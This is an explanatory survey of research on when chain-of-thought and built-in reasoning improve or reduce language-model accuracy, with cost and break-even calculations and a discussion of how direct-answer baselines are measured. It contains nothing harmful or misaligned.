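There are too many possible tasks to check them all for cases where reasoning does harm, so Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used psychology to narrow the search in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. They picked six tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate in words. They reasoned that a chain of thought also has to use words, so a task that is hard to describe in words might cause trouble for both people and models. They did not assume that models think as people do, and they expected that some of the six effects would not carry over.

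Three of the tasks did hurt the models:

- **Artificial grammar.** The model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to say whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o fell from 87.5% with direct answers to 64.4% with a chain, where guessing scores 50%.
- **Face recognition.** The model had to find the same person among five pictures of people who fitted one verbal description. All six models that could read images scored lower with a chain, by 2 to 14 points.
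- **Labels with exceptions.** The model had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average with direct answers and 12.5 with a chain.

The largest fall in accuracy on these three tasks was 36.3 points. On 440 of the grammar problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers and o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, scored 57.7%. GPT-4o is clearly the better choice of the two for this task. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from reasoning, because the two models also differ in their training, and Liu and colleagues couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning.

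The 23-point fall within GPT-4o is better evidence on that question. In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues also report that GPT-4o scored 62.5% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, compared with 94.0% when answering directly. If both scores come from the same 440 problems, which seems likely, prompting alone accounts for more than 31 of the 36 points.

Results on the other three tasks were mixed. Chain-of-thought often helped models spot logical contradictions, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 94% on one set, but it made no detectable difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water. The third task, the closest to an ordinary decision, was to choose the best of four apartments from descriptions of 80 features each. When the best apartment was only slightly better than the next, chain-of-thought raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 50% to 62%. People struggle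 with this task because they can't hold so many facts in mind, whereas the model had them all in its prompt and could roughly add up how much each one mattered. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6%, but mostly because it often gave no answer after reasoning.

The grammar task doesn't fit easily with a simple rule that chains help with symbolic problems, because the hidden grammar is a formal system and the task should count as symbolic. Whether a chain helps seems to depend on whether the model can find the right procedure. In the apartment task the procedure is obvious, but in the grammar task the model has to infer the rules from examples, and a chain probably commits it to whatever rule it can put into words. The vehicle task also suggests this, since with a chain GPT-4o got stuck at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score from following the general rule and ignoring the exceptions. When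 the prompt strongly told it to match licence plates, it did as well with a chain as when answering directly.

Liu and colleagues searched for failures, so their results don't show how common failures are. To check that their method finds more failures than chance would, they drew 100,000 random samples from Sprague and colleagues' comparisons. None had as large an average loss as Liu and colleagues' six tasks.

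### Medicine and law

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test on professional text. It covers 95 models and 87 tasks built from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score of 82 models. Of the 13 that improved, ten gained less than a point. The better models lost less, although GPT-4o still lost 3.5 points.

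The tasks include extracting drug names and summarising notes as well as choosing a diagnosis, so the averages don't describe decisions alone. Wu and colleagues also found a larger loss on items with longer chains. Direct answers declined much less on those same items, so their difficulty doesn't fully explain the result. The loss was smaller when the chain stayed close to the medical concepts in the record, which fits a task where the answer is mostly in the text and the model has little to calculate.

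*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports a slight gain from step-by-step prompting on clinical inference, from 19.6% to 22.6% on average across six models, but it used only 40 test items. Many of the chains seemed to justify an answer the model had already reached, and repeated percentages or a clinician's opinion without checking them.

Results in law vary even more. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) tested nine models on CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the correct summary of what a court decided. Seven models lost between 8.8 and 37.2 points when they reasoned first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 19.2. The suggested explanation is that those seven lost track of the multiple-choice format while reasoning. Format also explains the study's largest gain, 43.8 points on a contract test, where one model's direct answers had often been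 unreadable. Neither result is strong evidence about legal reasoning, and both depend on what counts as a direct answer.

*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 1,389 Chinese legal documents on insider trading. Even its standard prompt asked for a full chain of reasoning, so the study compared different reasoning prompts and had no direct answers as a baseline. One prompt gave the model a sequence of steps designed by legal experts, from how the inside information arose to the penalty. Another model graded the quality of the reasoning.

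The experts' steps raised GPT-4o's grade from 68 to 89 out of 100 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 95 to 63. Five of the seven models with built-in reasoning did worse with the experts' steps. Legal experts who read the outputs found that the imposed steps led these models to misapply the law and make up analysis. Prompts that let each model design its own steps did better than the experts' steps. DeepSeek-R1 was also the grader, so its own high starting grade should be treated with caution, but its grades agreed with those of human experts on 88% of a sample of 380 outputs. The grades measure the argument, so they don't show whether the verdicts were right.

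For some legal classification, the best choice may be a model that writes no reasoning. *PROSLEX* (2026) tests models on predicting the relevant section of India's penal code. InLegalBERT, a small language model specialised in Indian law, had the highest accuracy (0.82) when the task was prediction alone, but GPT-4 did best when the task also required an explanation. Built-in reasoning also has mixed effects on judgment. *BrainBench* (2026) found that it helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some questions where the first intuition was correct.

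### Does a verdict count as symbolic?

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits a "natural, well agreed-upon" formal system, and they treat this as a matter of degree. One of their datasets consists of murder mysteries in which the culprit is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. That rule is formal, but deciding whether a suspect had a motive takes common sense. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these mysteries from 70.8% to 87.6%, a far larger gain than on most non-mathematical tasks. It can therefore make verdicts much more accurate when there is a clear rule for combining the findings.

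Many professional decisions have the same mixture. For example, a regulator might use a model to recommend whether to charge a company director with insider trading. Under a hypothetical rule, the director must have bought shares while a merger was still secret, made more than 100,000 yuan, and known about the merger.

The merger talks began on March 3 and became public on April 28. The director bought 20,000 shares on April 14 at 12.40 yuan and sold them in May at 18.10, paying 1,500 yuan in fees. The first two conditions take only comparison and calculation. The purchase falls inside the secret period, and the profit of 20,000 × 5.70 − 1,500 = 112,500 yuan passes the threshold. The third condition, whether he knew about the talks, takes judgment, because no formula can weigh his two phone calls to an old friend who was a lawyer on the deal against his years of buying the same shares every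 spring.

Suppose the model must get both the calculation and the judgment right, and errors in the two are independent. The accuracies below are illustrative.

| | Calculation correct | Judgment correct | Verdict correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| Chain of thought, judgment unaffected | 98% | 85% | 83% |
| Chain of thought, judgment worse | 98% | 70% | 69% |
| Stronger model, direct answer | 97% | 85% | 82% |

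The chain adds 15 points if it leaves the model's judgment unchanged, but almost nothing if it also makes some correct judgments wrong. With a stronger model that can do the arithmetic in one pass, a chain could add only about one point. The user could instead have ordinary software check the dates and compute the profit, and ask the model only whether the director knew. That would raise the verdict's accuracy to about 85% without any written reasoning, and any further improvement would have to come from better judgment.

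## The case that built-in reasoning has made the prompt redundant

The advice to ask for reasoning only on certain tasks assumes that the user decides whether the model reasons. That is mostly no longer true of the most capable models of late 2026, which usually reason before answering without being asked. Some keep reasoning even when told to answer directly. This leads to a third view, that adding "think step by step" to a prompt now helps very little, and the choice that still matters is which model to run and at what effort setting.

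Someone can hold this view and still agree that reasoning helps with arithmetic and does little for commonsense questions. The dispute is over what the prompt adds when the model would have reasoned anyway.

### What the phrase added for eight models

The most direct test comes from the Wharton School's *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025). The study ran five ordinary models and three with built-in reasoning on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at PhD level. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of three conditions: told to answer directly without thinking, told to think step by step, and given neither instruction.

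Repeating each question 25 times let them measure consistency as well as accuracy. Besides the average, they counted the questions that a model got right in at least 13 (51%), at least 23 (90%) and all 25 of its attempts. The table gives the change, in percentage points, from the direct instruction to the step-by-step one.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Change in questions right all 25 times |
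|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | between +4.4 and +11.7 | no significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4 (not significant) | significant fall |
| o4-mini (built-in reasoning) | +3.1 | no significant change |
| o3-mini (built-in reasoning) | +2.9 | no significant change |
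| Gemini 2.5 Flash (built-in reasoning) | −3.3 | −13.1 |

Step-by-step answers took 5 to 15 seconds longer on the ordinary models and 10 to 20 seconds (20 to 80%) longer on the reasoning models. Results at the thresholds changed little for the three reasoning models, apart from a 5.6-point gain for o4-mini at 51% and a 7.1-point loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash at 90%.

Reasoning can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of questions it gets right every time. Suppose a test has 40 easy questions, which a model always gets right when it answers directly, and 60 hard ones, which it gets right 10% of the time. Its average accuracy is 46%, and it gets 40 questions right every time. Now suppose that reasoning raises accuracy on the hard questions to 30% but causes errors on 2% of attempts at the easy ones. The average rises to 57%. But the chance of getting an easy question right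 25 times in a row is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, so the model now gets only about 24 questions right on all 25 attempts. Meincke and colleagues explain their own results similarly, saying that reasoning helps on difficult questions but sometimes triggers errors on questions the model would otherwise get right.

For most decisions, the average error rate is the right figure to use in calculating the break-even price of an error, because a system that handles each case once makes errors at that rate. The number of questions answered correctly on every run matters when the same case comes back, for instance when two loan applicants with identical records should get the same answer.

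The conclusion that the gain on reasoning models rarely justifies the time is a little too strong for o4-mini. If the extra 15 seconds produce 1,500 tokens at $15 per million, a 3.1-point gain costs about 73 cents per avoided error, which many users would pay when nobody is waiting. If someone is waiting and their time is worth $1 a minute, the cost rises to nearly $9. The prompt isn't worth adding for Gemini 2.5 Flash, however expensive errors are, because accuracy fell. Users can't tell in advance which kind of model they have, and the possible gain is only about three points.

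The study is limited to one science test and three reasoning models, which their makers have since replaced several times. Its large gains on ordinary models were measured against a prompt that forbade reasoning. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction, many models wrote out steps anyway, and asking for steps then had little effect. That finding supports the third view better than the small gains on o3-mini and o4-mini do, because it means asking for steps had begun to lose its value even for models without dedicated reasoning training.

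### From an instruction to a setting

Over the following year and a half, providers moved control over reasoning out of the prompt. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned only if the request switched reasoning on. Claude Opus 5 reasoned by default, though users could turn it off at high effort or below. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, reasoning was always on in both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and a request to disable it on Fable 5.2 returned an error.

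OpenAI also removed the option to turn reasoning off in its mid-priced Sol models. GPT-6 Sol accepts an effort setting of "none", but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol do not. At Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash lets users set the reasoning budget to zero. The lowest setting is "minimal" on Gemini 3.6 Flash and "low" on Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

The next table shows what a user could choose in November 2026. The OpenAI rows come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and the Gemini rows from Google Cloud.

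| Model | Can the user switch reasoning off? | Effort settings | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No setting for it | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Nearly, with "minimal" | minimal, low, medium, high | minimal |

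Default effort settings affect the bill without users noticing. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Fable 5.2 to one level higher, so a user who switches from Opus to Fable without specifying the effort gets the higher level and also pays twice as much per token.

Reasoning settings don't fix how much a model reasons. Anthropic calls effort soft guidance and doesn't promise a token count. At low effort Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, at medium it may skip it, at high it almost always reasons, and at the top two levels it always does. Google Cloud warns that a Gemini model may answer some requests without reasoning even when a level is set. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that in that programming tool, effort also governs how many files the model reads and how much it checks its work. A comparison of two effort levels on an agent's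 task therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes.

For decision tasks, providers often recommend less reasoning than their best models allow. Google lists classification, such as deciding whether an email asks for a meeting, among the easy tasks that don't require reasoning, although according to the same page users cannot turn reasoning off entirely on Gemini 3 models. OpenAI recommends its "none" reasoning setting for classification and "medium" for work that needs planning and judgement, and it reserves "xhigh" for cases where the user's own tests show a clear benefit. A charging recommendation or a diagnosis is formally a classification but also needs judgement, so the task's label doesn't determine which setting to choose.

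Prompts have also become less effective at stopping reasoning. In July 2026 Anthropic still suggested the line "Answer directly without deliberating" to suppress reasoning on a single message. Such lines usually worked with Claude Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.2, they did not stop the model from reasoning at medium effort or above, and the company now tells developers to delete them and lower the effort setting.

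Always-on reasoning also gives users less control over majority voting. Self-consistency samples its chains at a chosen temperature, but OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature parameter from GPT-6 requests when reasoning effort is above "none", and Anthropic tells them to leave it out for Fable 5.2. Users can still call the model several times and count the answers, but they can no longer use temperature to control how much the answers vary.

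Google, OpenAI and Anthropic bill users for the full reasoning behind the summaries they show. One usage record in Anthropic's documentation shows 348 output tokens, of which 312 were reasoning. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, that reply would cost about 1.4 cents, including about 0.14 cents for the visible part.

### What another level of effort buys

If effort is the choice that matters, a user needs to know how much accuracy each level adds. Wani and colleagues collected 151 results, each from one model configuration on one of seven benchmarks, and compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. Their Token Economy Score is the accuracy gain in points divided by the factor by which tokens grow. The token counts include hidden reasoning and visible output but not the prompt.

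On MMLU-Pro, their figures imply that GPT-5.2 at medium effort gained roughly 4.5 points over its non-reasoning counterpart while writing about 3.4 times as many tokens. At extra-high effort it gained about 6 points while writing some 20 times as many. Dividing the points gained by the token multiple gives about 1.3 at medium effort and 0.3 at extra-high. Going from medium to extra-high effort added about 1.5 points for nearly six times the tokens.

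Wani and colleagues' break-even score of 1 is only a convention, and it is harsh on short answers. It also misjudges gains that need no extra tokens, because the score divides by the whole token multiplier, which is 1 when no tokens are added. A model that gained 0.9 points with no extra tokens would score 0.9, and they would class its reasoning as marginal. The score works better for ranking tasks than for deciding whether reasoning is worth its extra tokens.

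The ranking is fairly clear. Scores were highest where each step limits the next:

- **Sequential tasks.** AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, had the highest average, and the coding test LiveCodeBench also averaged above 1.
- **Instructions with several constraints.** IFBench, which tests whether a model follows them, averaged above 1 as well.
- **Knowledge questions.** MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond scored low despite their difficulty, which Wani and colleagues put down partly to the fact that extra reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.
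- **Questions at the edge of research.** Humanity's Last Exam showed slightly positive returns. On CritPt, a set of research problems in physics, the baselines scored near zero, so a gain can look efficient while most answers remain wrong.

This pattern for built-in reasoning is close to the one Sprague and colleagues found for prompted reasoning in models two years older. But "knowledge" is a poor label for MMLU-Pro, because many of its questions involve calculation, and prompted reasoning helped GPT-4o mainly on those. A likelier reason for the low score in 2026 is that good models now do most of these calculations without dedicated reasoning. Wani and colleagues also allow for this, noting that a strong baseline leaves little room for improvement.

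The table shows the results when users of the same model family raised the effort. The growth in tokens at each step is the accuracy change divided by the score that Wani and colleagues give for that step.

| Model and step | Benchmark | Accuracy change in points | Growth in tokens | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | AIME 2025 | +2.3 | 2.3 times | 8.0 → 3.8 |
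| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | MMLU-Pro | +1.5 | 5.9 times | 1.3 → 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | LiveCodeBench | −0.5 | 3.3 times | 3.3 → 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5, high to xhigh | GPQA Diamond | +0.3 | 1.7 times | 1.1 → 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | GPQA Diamond | −1.7 | 2.7 times | 0.7 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | Humanity's Last Exam | +2.4 | 1.6 times | 1.2 → 0.9 |

Wani and colleagues attribute the two negative rows to overthinking, in which extra tokens introduce spurious alternatives or lead the model away from its instructions. Chance could also plausibly explain them. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so DeepSeek's loss is about three questions, and the half-point loss on LiveCodeBench is smaller still. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so GPT-5.2's gain there is less than one question. The table supports the weaker claim that the top settings add little on most of these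 tests, which is enough to make them a poor default.

Comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning ones isolates the effect of reasoning less well than comparing effort levels. Some open-weight models, such as Qwen's, can run the same weights with reasoning on or off, so nothing else differs. In closed families, the two versions may also differ in their training. Google offered no Gemini model without reasoning, so Wani and colleagues compared Gemini with the best non-reasoning model from any company, and the difference therefore also reflects general ability. They also had to discard the Grok 4.20 pair because the non-reasoning version wrote 870,000 tokens on IFBench, probably by getting stuck in a loop, while the reasoning version wrote 48,000.

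Lenovo sells servers, but that has little bearing on the score, because the score contains no prices and the advice to reason less would reduce demand for computing. Lenovo's interest matters more to a separate argument by Wani and colleagues, that low-scoring work can become affordable on a company's own hardware. They put the cost of one run of Qwen3-235B on MMLU-Pro at $92.07 in the cloud and $6.85 on their test server.

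### Long reasoning on easy questions

When users let a model decide how much to reason, it matches effort to difficulty imperfectly. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a range of reasoning models on five trivial questions, such as what the capital of Australia is or how many days February has in a leap year. Every model answered correctly, but they used hundreds of tokens on average. Most open-weight models used about four times as many tokens as the most token-efficient closed ones, and the Magistral models from the French company Mistral used up to ten times as many. When asked which continent Brazil is on, DeepSeek-R1 recalled the answer at once, but its reasoning went on to double-check it, speculate about whether the question was for a school assignment, and consider adding that Brazil is in the southern hemisphere.

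Reasoning length varied as much on harder questions. On one competition problem about apples on six trees, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 3,104 reasoning tokens and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b used only 268, and both answered 220. gpt-oss-120b wrote in clipped phrases and rechecked its result far less. Users can't judge a model's cost from its price per token alone, because a model with a lower price may use many times more tokens. The sample was small, with five trivia questions and six mathematics problems, but it is enough to show a gap this wide.

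*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models with built-in reasoning, describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. Models often write too much on simple problems and too little on complex ones. On trivial questions, some write tens or hundreds of times as much as a non-reasoning model for a marginal gain.

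The survey traces the excess to different points in the process. A model may list many candidate solutions without following a promising one to the end, or work through a trivial step at length. Many models keep checking an answer that is already correct. This is especially common when a question is missing a premise, because the model identifies the gap early and then speculates about what the user meant. Such questions matter for decisions because the record is often incomplete and the right action may be to ask for more information.

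Hu and colleagues also report that wrong answers tend to come with longer chains than right ones. This is weak evidence that longer chains cause errors, since hard questions produce both. Experiments that vary the effort on the same questions are more informative, and the ones above mostly found small gains.

Occasional extreme cases can matter more to a budget than the average. In June 2026 a developer reported on Google's forum, in the post *thinkingLevel*, that a 42-token prompt at the low setting had used 63,853 reasoning tokens and returned no answer. The developer counted 36 calls within two days that used between 60,000 and 65,000 tokens. This is one person's report, and the calls had web search enabled, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. At $15 per million tokens, one such failure would cost about 96 cents, as much as 80 normal decisions with 800 reasoning tokens each.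 An output limit caps the loss, but it also cuts off long reasoning that would have reached an answer.

### Choosing a model and an effort level together

The break-even method from the case for spending more works for effort levels as well as prompts, but models and effort levels belong in one list because a cheaper model at high effort is an alternative to an expensive one at low effort. The accuracies and token counts below are invented. The large model costs $40 per million output tokens and the mid-sized one $10.

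| Configuration | Output tokens | Token cost | Accuracy | Break-even price of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 300 | $0.012 | 93.0% | |
| Mid-sized model, high effort | 2,500 | $0.025 | 94.0% | $1.30 |
| Large model, medium effort | 900 | $0.036 | 94.0% | no gain, drop |
| Large model, high effort | 2,500 | $0.100 | 94.2% | $37.50 |

When nobody is waiting, the mid-sized model is the better choice because it does as well as the large model at medium effort for less money. If a person is waiting at $1 a minute and both models write 100 tokens a second, the large model at medium effort becomes cheaper. It costs about 19 cents a decision, against about 44 cents for the mid-sized model, which takes 25 seconds. A user who adjusted only the large model's effort would miss the better choice when nobody is waiting. The figures also need to be measured again for each new model,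 and Anthropic advises developers to rerun their comparison of effort levels even when moving from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

"Think step by step" still has some use on the cheaper models. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accept a reasoning setting of "none", and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite defaults to "minimal". A high-volume screening system would probably use these models, and a short written chain of thought may be cheaper with them than a reasoning mode of unpredictable length.

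Other instructions can change results even on a model that always reasons, because they contain information that the generic phrase lacks. A worked example helped Llama 3.1 70B assign people to jobs when the phrase alone had not, while the legal experts' sequence of steps made DeepSeek-R1's analysis worse. A user who has their own rule for weighing evidence, or their own definition of abuse on their platform, still has to put it in the prompt, whatever the model's effort level.

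## What counts as a direct answer

All three views measure the benefit of the extra tokens by subtracting a model's accuracy when it answers directly from its accuracy when it reasons. This works only if the direct answers contain no reasoning, but those of many current models do. Meincke and colleagues saw a sign of this when they found that asking for steps added little for models that had not been told to skip them. With the same model and questions, a user will find a small gain from chain of thought if the direct replies already contain reasoning, but may find a large one if those replies are cut off after a few words.

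### Requested and forced answers

Ariel and colleagues compared the two ways of getting a direct answer. In the requested baseline, the prompt asks for the final answer without any working, but the length of the reply is not limited. In the forced baseline, the evaluator writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and lets the model add at most 16 tokens, which leaves room for a number but not for a calculation. On one question about dividing 10 by 2/3, a model wrote 218 tokens with a chain of thought and got the answer right. In the forced baseline, it wrote 12 tokens and got the answer wrong. In the requested baseline, it wrote 84 tokens, which included working.

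In one set of 20 earlier comparisons, only four constrained the direct answer. The rest asked for a direct answer, showed examples that contained only answers, or gave the question with no instruction. Sprague and colleagues told models to answer immediately and checked that the answer came early in the output on average. This check would detect a model that always reasoned first, but it could miss a minority of long replies.

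In the main experiment, Ariel and colleagues ran 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters with a chain of thought and under both baselines, each with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. They held back a fourth benchmark until they had finished analysing the others. This was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They then repeated the experiment with six larger models. They also ran Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, on a sample of the questions with its reasoning mode switched off.

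### How much reasoning got through

They counted a requested direct answer as long if it ran past 16 tokens. The share of long answers, *w*, averaged 43% on each mathematics benchmark and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, and ranged from 0% to 100% across individual models on GSM8K. It depended heavily on the wording of the request. With no instruction about working, every GSM8K answer was long. With the bluntest instruction, which forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", a third were still long.

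Length is an imperfect sign of reasoning. Another model read a sample of 2,525 requested answers and found a reasoning step in at most 1% of the short ones, and in 44% of the long ones on BIG-Bench Hard, 63% on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. Most of the other long answers only added text such as a restatement of the question, so *w* is an upper limit on how often a model reasons. But on the same MATH-500 questions, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chains of thought. Models also wrote long answers more often on harder questions, where reasoning has more errors to prevent.

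On 398 MATH-500 questions, Qwen4-Max gave long answers 79% of the time. A chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. The table gives its results on the smaller samples, with 100 questions from each benchmark. (For HotpotQA, where many answers are long names, the forced limit and the cut-off for a long answer in this table are 64 tokens.)

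| Qwen4-Max | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long requested answers (*w*) | 76% | 76% | 39% | 1% |
| Gain over requested answers, points | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Gain over forced answers, points | 6.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| Forced gain × (1 − *w*), points | 1.5 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The difference between the baselines varies by model, so the choice of baseline can change which model gains more from a chain of thought. Suppose model A scores 80% with a chain of thought and 30% when forced to answer, while model B scores 60% and 30%. Against forced answers, A gains 50 points and B gains 30. If A reasons in 80% of its requested answers and B in none, A's requested accuracy rises to about 70% and its gain falls to 10 points, while B still gains 30. In the 29-model panel, changing the baseline reversed which of two models gained more in 18% of pairs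 on BIG-Bench Hard and 21% on MATH-500, with the third main benchmark in between. Changing only the prompt template reversed 4% to 8% of pairs.

### The correction by 1 − w

The last row of the table estimates the gain over requested answers from the gain over forced ones. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chains of thought (accuracy *C*) and short ones are as accurate as forced answers (accuracy *F*). Requested accuracy is then *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*, and the gain over it is

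$$C - [wC + (1-w)F] = (1-w)(C-F)$$

For Qwen4-Max on the 398 questions, this gives 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The correction is easy to compute because *w* requires only the lengths of the answers, not an answer key. On the mathematics benchmarks, a count from 50 questions was almost as good as one from the full run.

On MATH-500, 84 of 406 pairs of models ranked differently by forced gain than by requested gain, and the correction reduced that number to 24. On GSM8K, it reduced the number from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction helped only when the scoring accepted correct answers in the wrong format, where it reduced the number from 85 of 378 pairs to 47.

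It failed on HotpotQA, leaving 88 of 406 pairs misordered, compared with 84 without it. Long answers there were often just long names, and only 20% of those over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step. Chains of thought also helped so little on HotpotQA that small differences between baselines were enough to reorder the models. Both problems could affect decision tasks, where gains are often small and a long reply may be a formatted verdict with no reasoning.

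### Yes-or-no decisions

Most of the large differences come from mathematics with free-form answers, whereas a decision usually has a short list of options. The number of options strongly affects how often a model gives only the answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with built-in reasoning switched off or, for Gemini 3 Flash, set to its minimum. Most models gave only the answer on 80% to 100% of yes/no questions. On multiple-choice questions, the share ranged from near zero to 95% across models, and on open-ended mathematics it was close to zero for every model.

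They then added the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." The share of answers with visible reasoning fell from 5% to 0.1% on yes/no questions and from 46% to 5% on multiple-choice questions, but was still 62% on open-ended questions. Accuracy stayed at about 85% on yes/no questions but fell by about 15 points on average on open-ended ones. So for a yes/no verdict, a firmly worded request gives something close to a forced answer, and the choice of baseline should matter much less than it did for Qwen4-Max on mathematics.

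Rewriting a question can change whether the model answers it directly. Lei and colleagues rewrote numerical multiple-choice questions to ask Qwen3-32B whether a proposed answer was correct. The share of replies that gave only the answer rose from 10.5% to 62.5%, while accuracy barely changed, from 77.8% to 78.9%. However, a guess is more likely to be right on a yes/no question, so the model may have handled the rewritten questions slightly less well.

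Forcing an answer can itself raise or lower accuracy. When Lei and colleagues began the answer for four of the models, average accuracy fell by 9 points on yes/no questions. Lost reasoning can't explain much of that drop, because the models had written so little of it without forcing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest score, 56%, and it often left the answer box empty or unclosed and wrote its verdict elsewhere. In the 29-model panel, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote any working when asked for an answer, yet on MATH-500 it scored 36.2% on requested answers and 50.7% on forced ones. A gain over forced answers therefore includes some effect of the forcing itself.

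Strict scoring can also inflate the measured gain from a chain of thought. When asked to answer GSM8K questions directly, Qwen3.5-122B usually gave a bare number without the requested box. Accepting bare numbers raised its accuracy on these direct answers from 11.4% to 40.2% and reduced the gain from a chain of thought from 85.4 points to 56.8.

When a model has built-in reasoning, a user also has to check for reasoning tokens that don't appear in the reply. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, logged these tokens across ten multiple-choice benchmarks and found that GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when they requested no reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting that turned reasoning off. They measured the effect of reasoning only in models whose logs showed zero reasoning tokens in the off condition. Turning it on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

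### What reasoning in the baseline does to the cost

For a user who would otherwise ask the model for a short answer, the relevant gain is the one over those requested answers, and it may be small. But those answers already contain some reasoning, so a chain of thought also adds fewer tokens than it would to answers without any.

Let a chain of thought take *T_C* tokens and a forced answer *T_F*, at a price of *p* per token. If long requested answers match chains of thought in length as well as accuracy, the extra tokens shrink by the same factor as the gain, and the break-even price of error does not change:

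$$\frac{p\,(1-w)(T_C - T_F)}{(1-w)(C-F)} = \frac{p\,(T_C - T_F)}{C-F}$$

At $15 per million tokens, with the 400-token chain and 20-token answer used earlier, a 16-point gain over forced answers costs 3.6 cents per avoided error. With *w* at 79%, a requested answer averages about 320 tokens, so the chain adds only 80 tokens. The corrected gain is 3.4 points, and the cost per avoided error is again 3.6 cents.

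When a model writes out reasoning despite being told not to, the reasoning is probably shorter than a full chain, as in the division example (84 tokens against 218). The next table uses Qwen4-Max's measured gains and an assumed average of 150 tokens for these answers. Its token counts are illustrative.

| Method | Average output tokens | Price of 1,000 decisions | Accuracy above forced answers | Break-even price against the row above |
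|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 20 | $0.30 | | |
| Requested answer | 123 | $1.84 | 13.3 points | $0.01 |
| Chain of thought | 400 | $6.00 | 16.0 points | $0.15 |

Most of the benefit comes from the reasoning that the user tried to prevent, which costs about a cent per avoided error. The full chain then costs 15 cents for each further error avoided, which is still cheap for most decisions. Combining the gain from one baseline with the token count from the other gives the wrong cost. For example, charging all 380 extra tokens against the 2.7-point gain gives 21 cents per avoided error. If the long requested answers were as long as chains, the correct figure would be about 4 cents, so 21 cents would overstate the cost nearly fivefold.

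The same reasoning applies to delay. At 100 tokens a second, the average requested answer in the table takes 1.2 seconds, and the chain adds 2.8 seconds. If a person's waiting time costs $1 a minute, replacing the requested answer with the chain is worthwhile only when an error costs at least $1.87. The threshold for replacing the forced answer is 43 cents.

A supposedly direct baseline can use many tokens. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-8B averaged 958 tokens on MATH-500 with its reasoning mode off and 4,384 with it on, and scored 82.9% and 92.8%. The paper describes the long replies in the off mode as reasoning that leaked through, but its example prompt asks the model to reason step by step. If all the prompts did, the baseline was a prompted chain of thought, and built-in reasoning added 9.9 points to it. At $0.50 per million tokens, the extra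 3,426 tokens cost 1.7 cents per avoided error. Ignoring the baseline's tokens would raise that figure to 2.2 cents.

### Which claims survive

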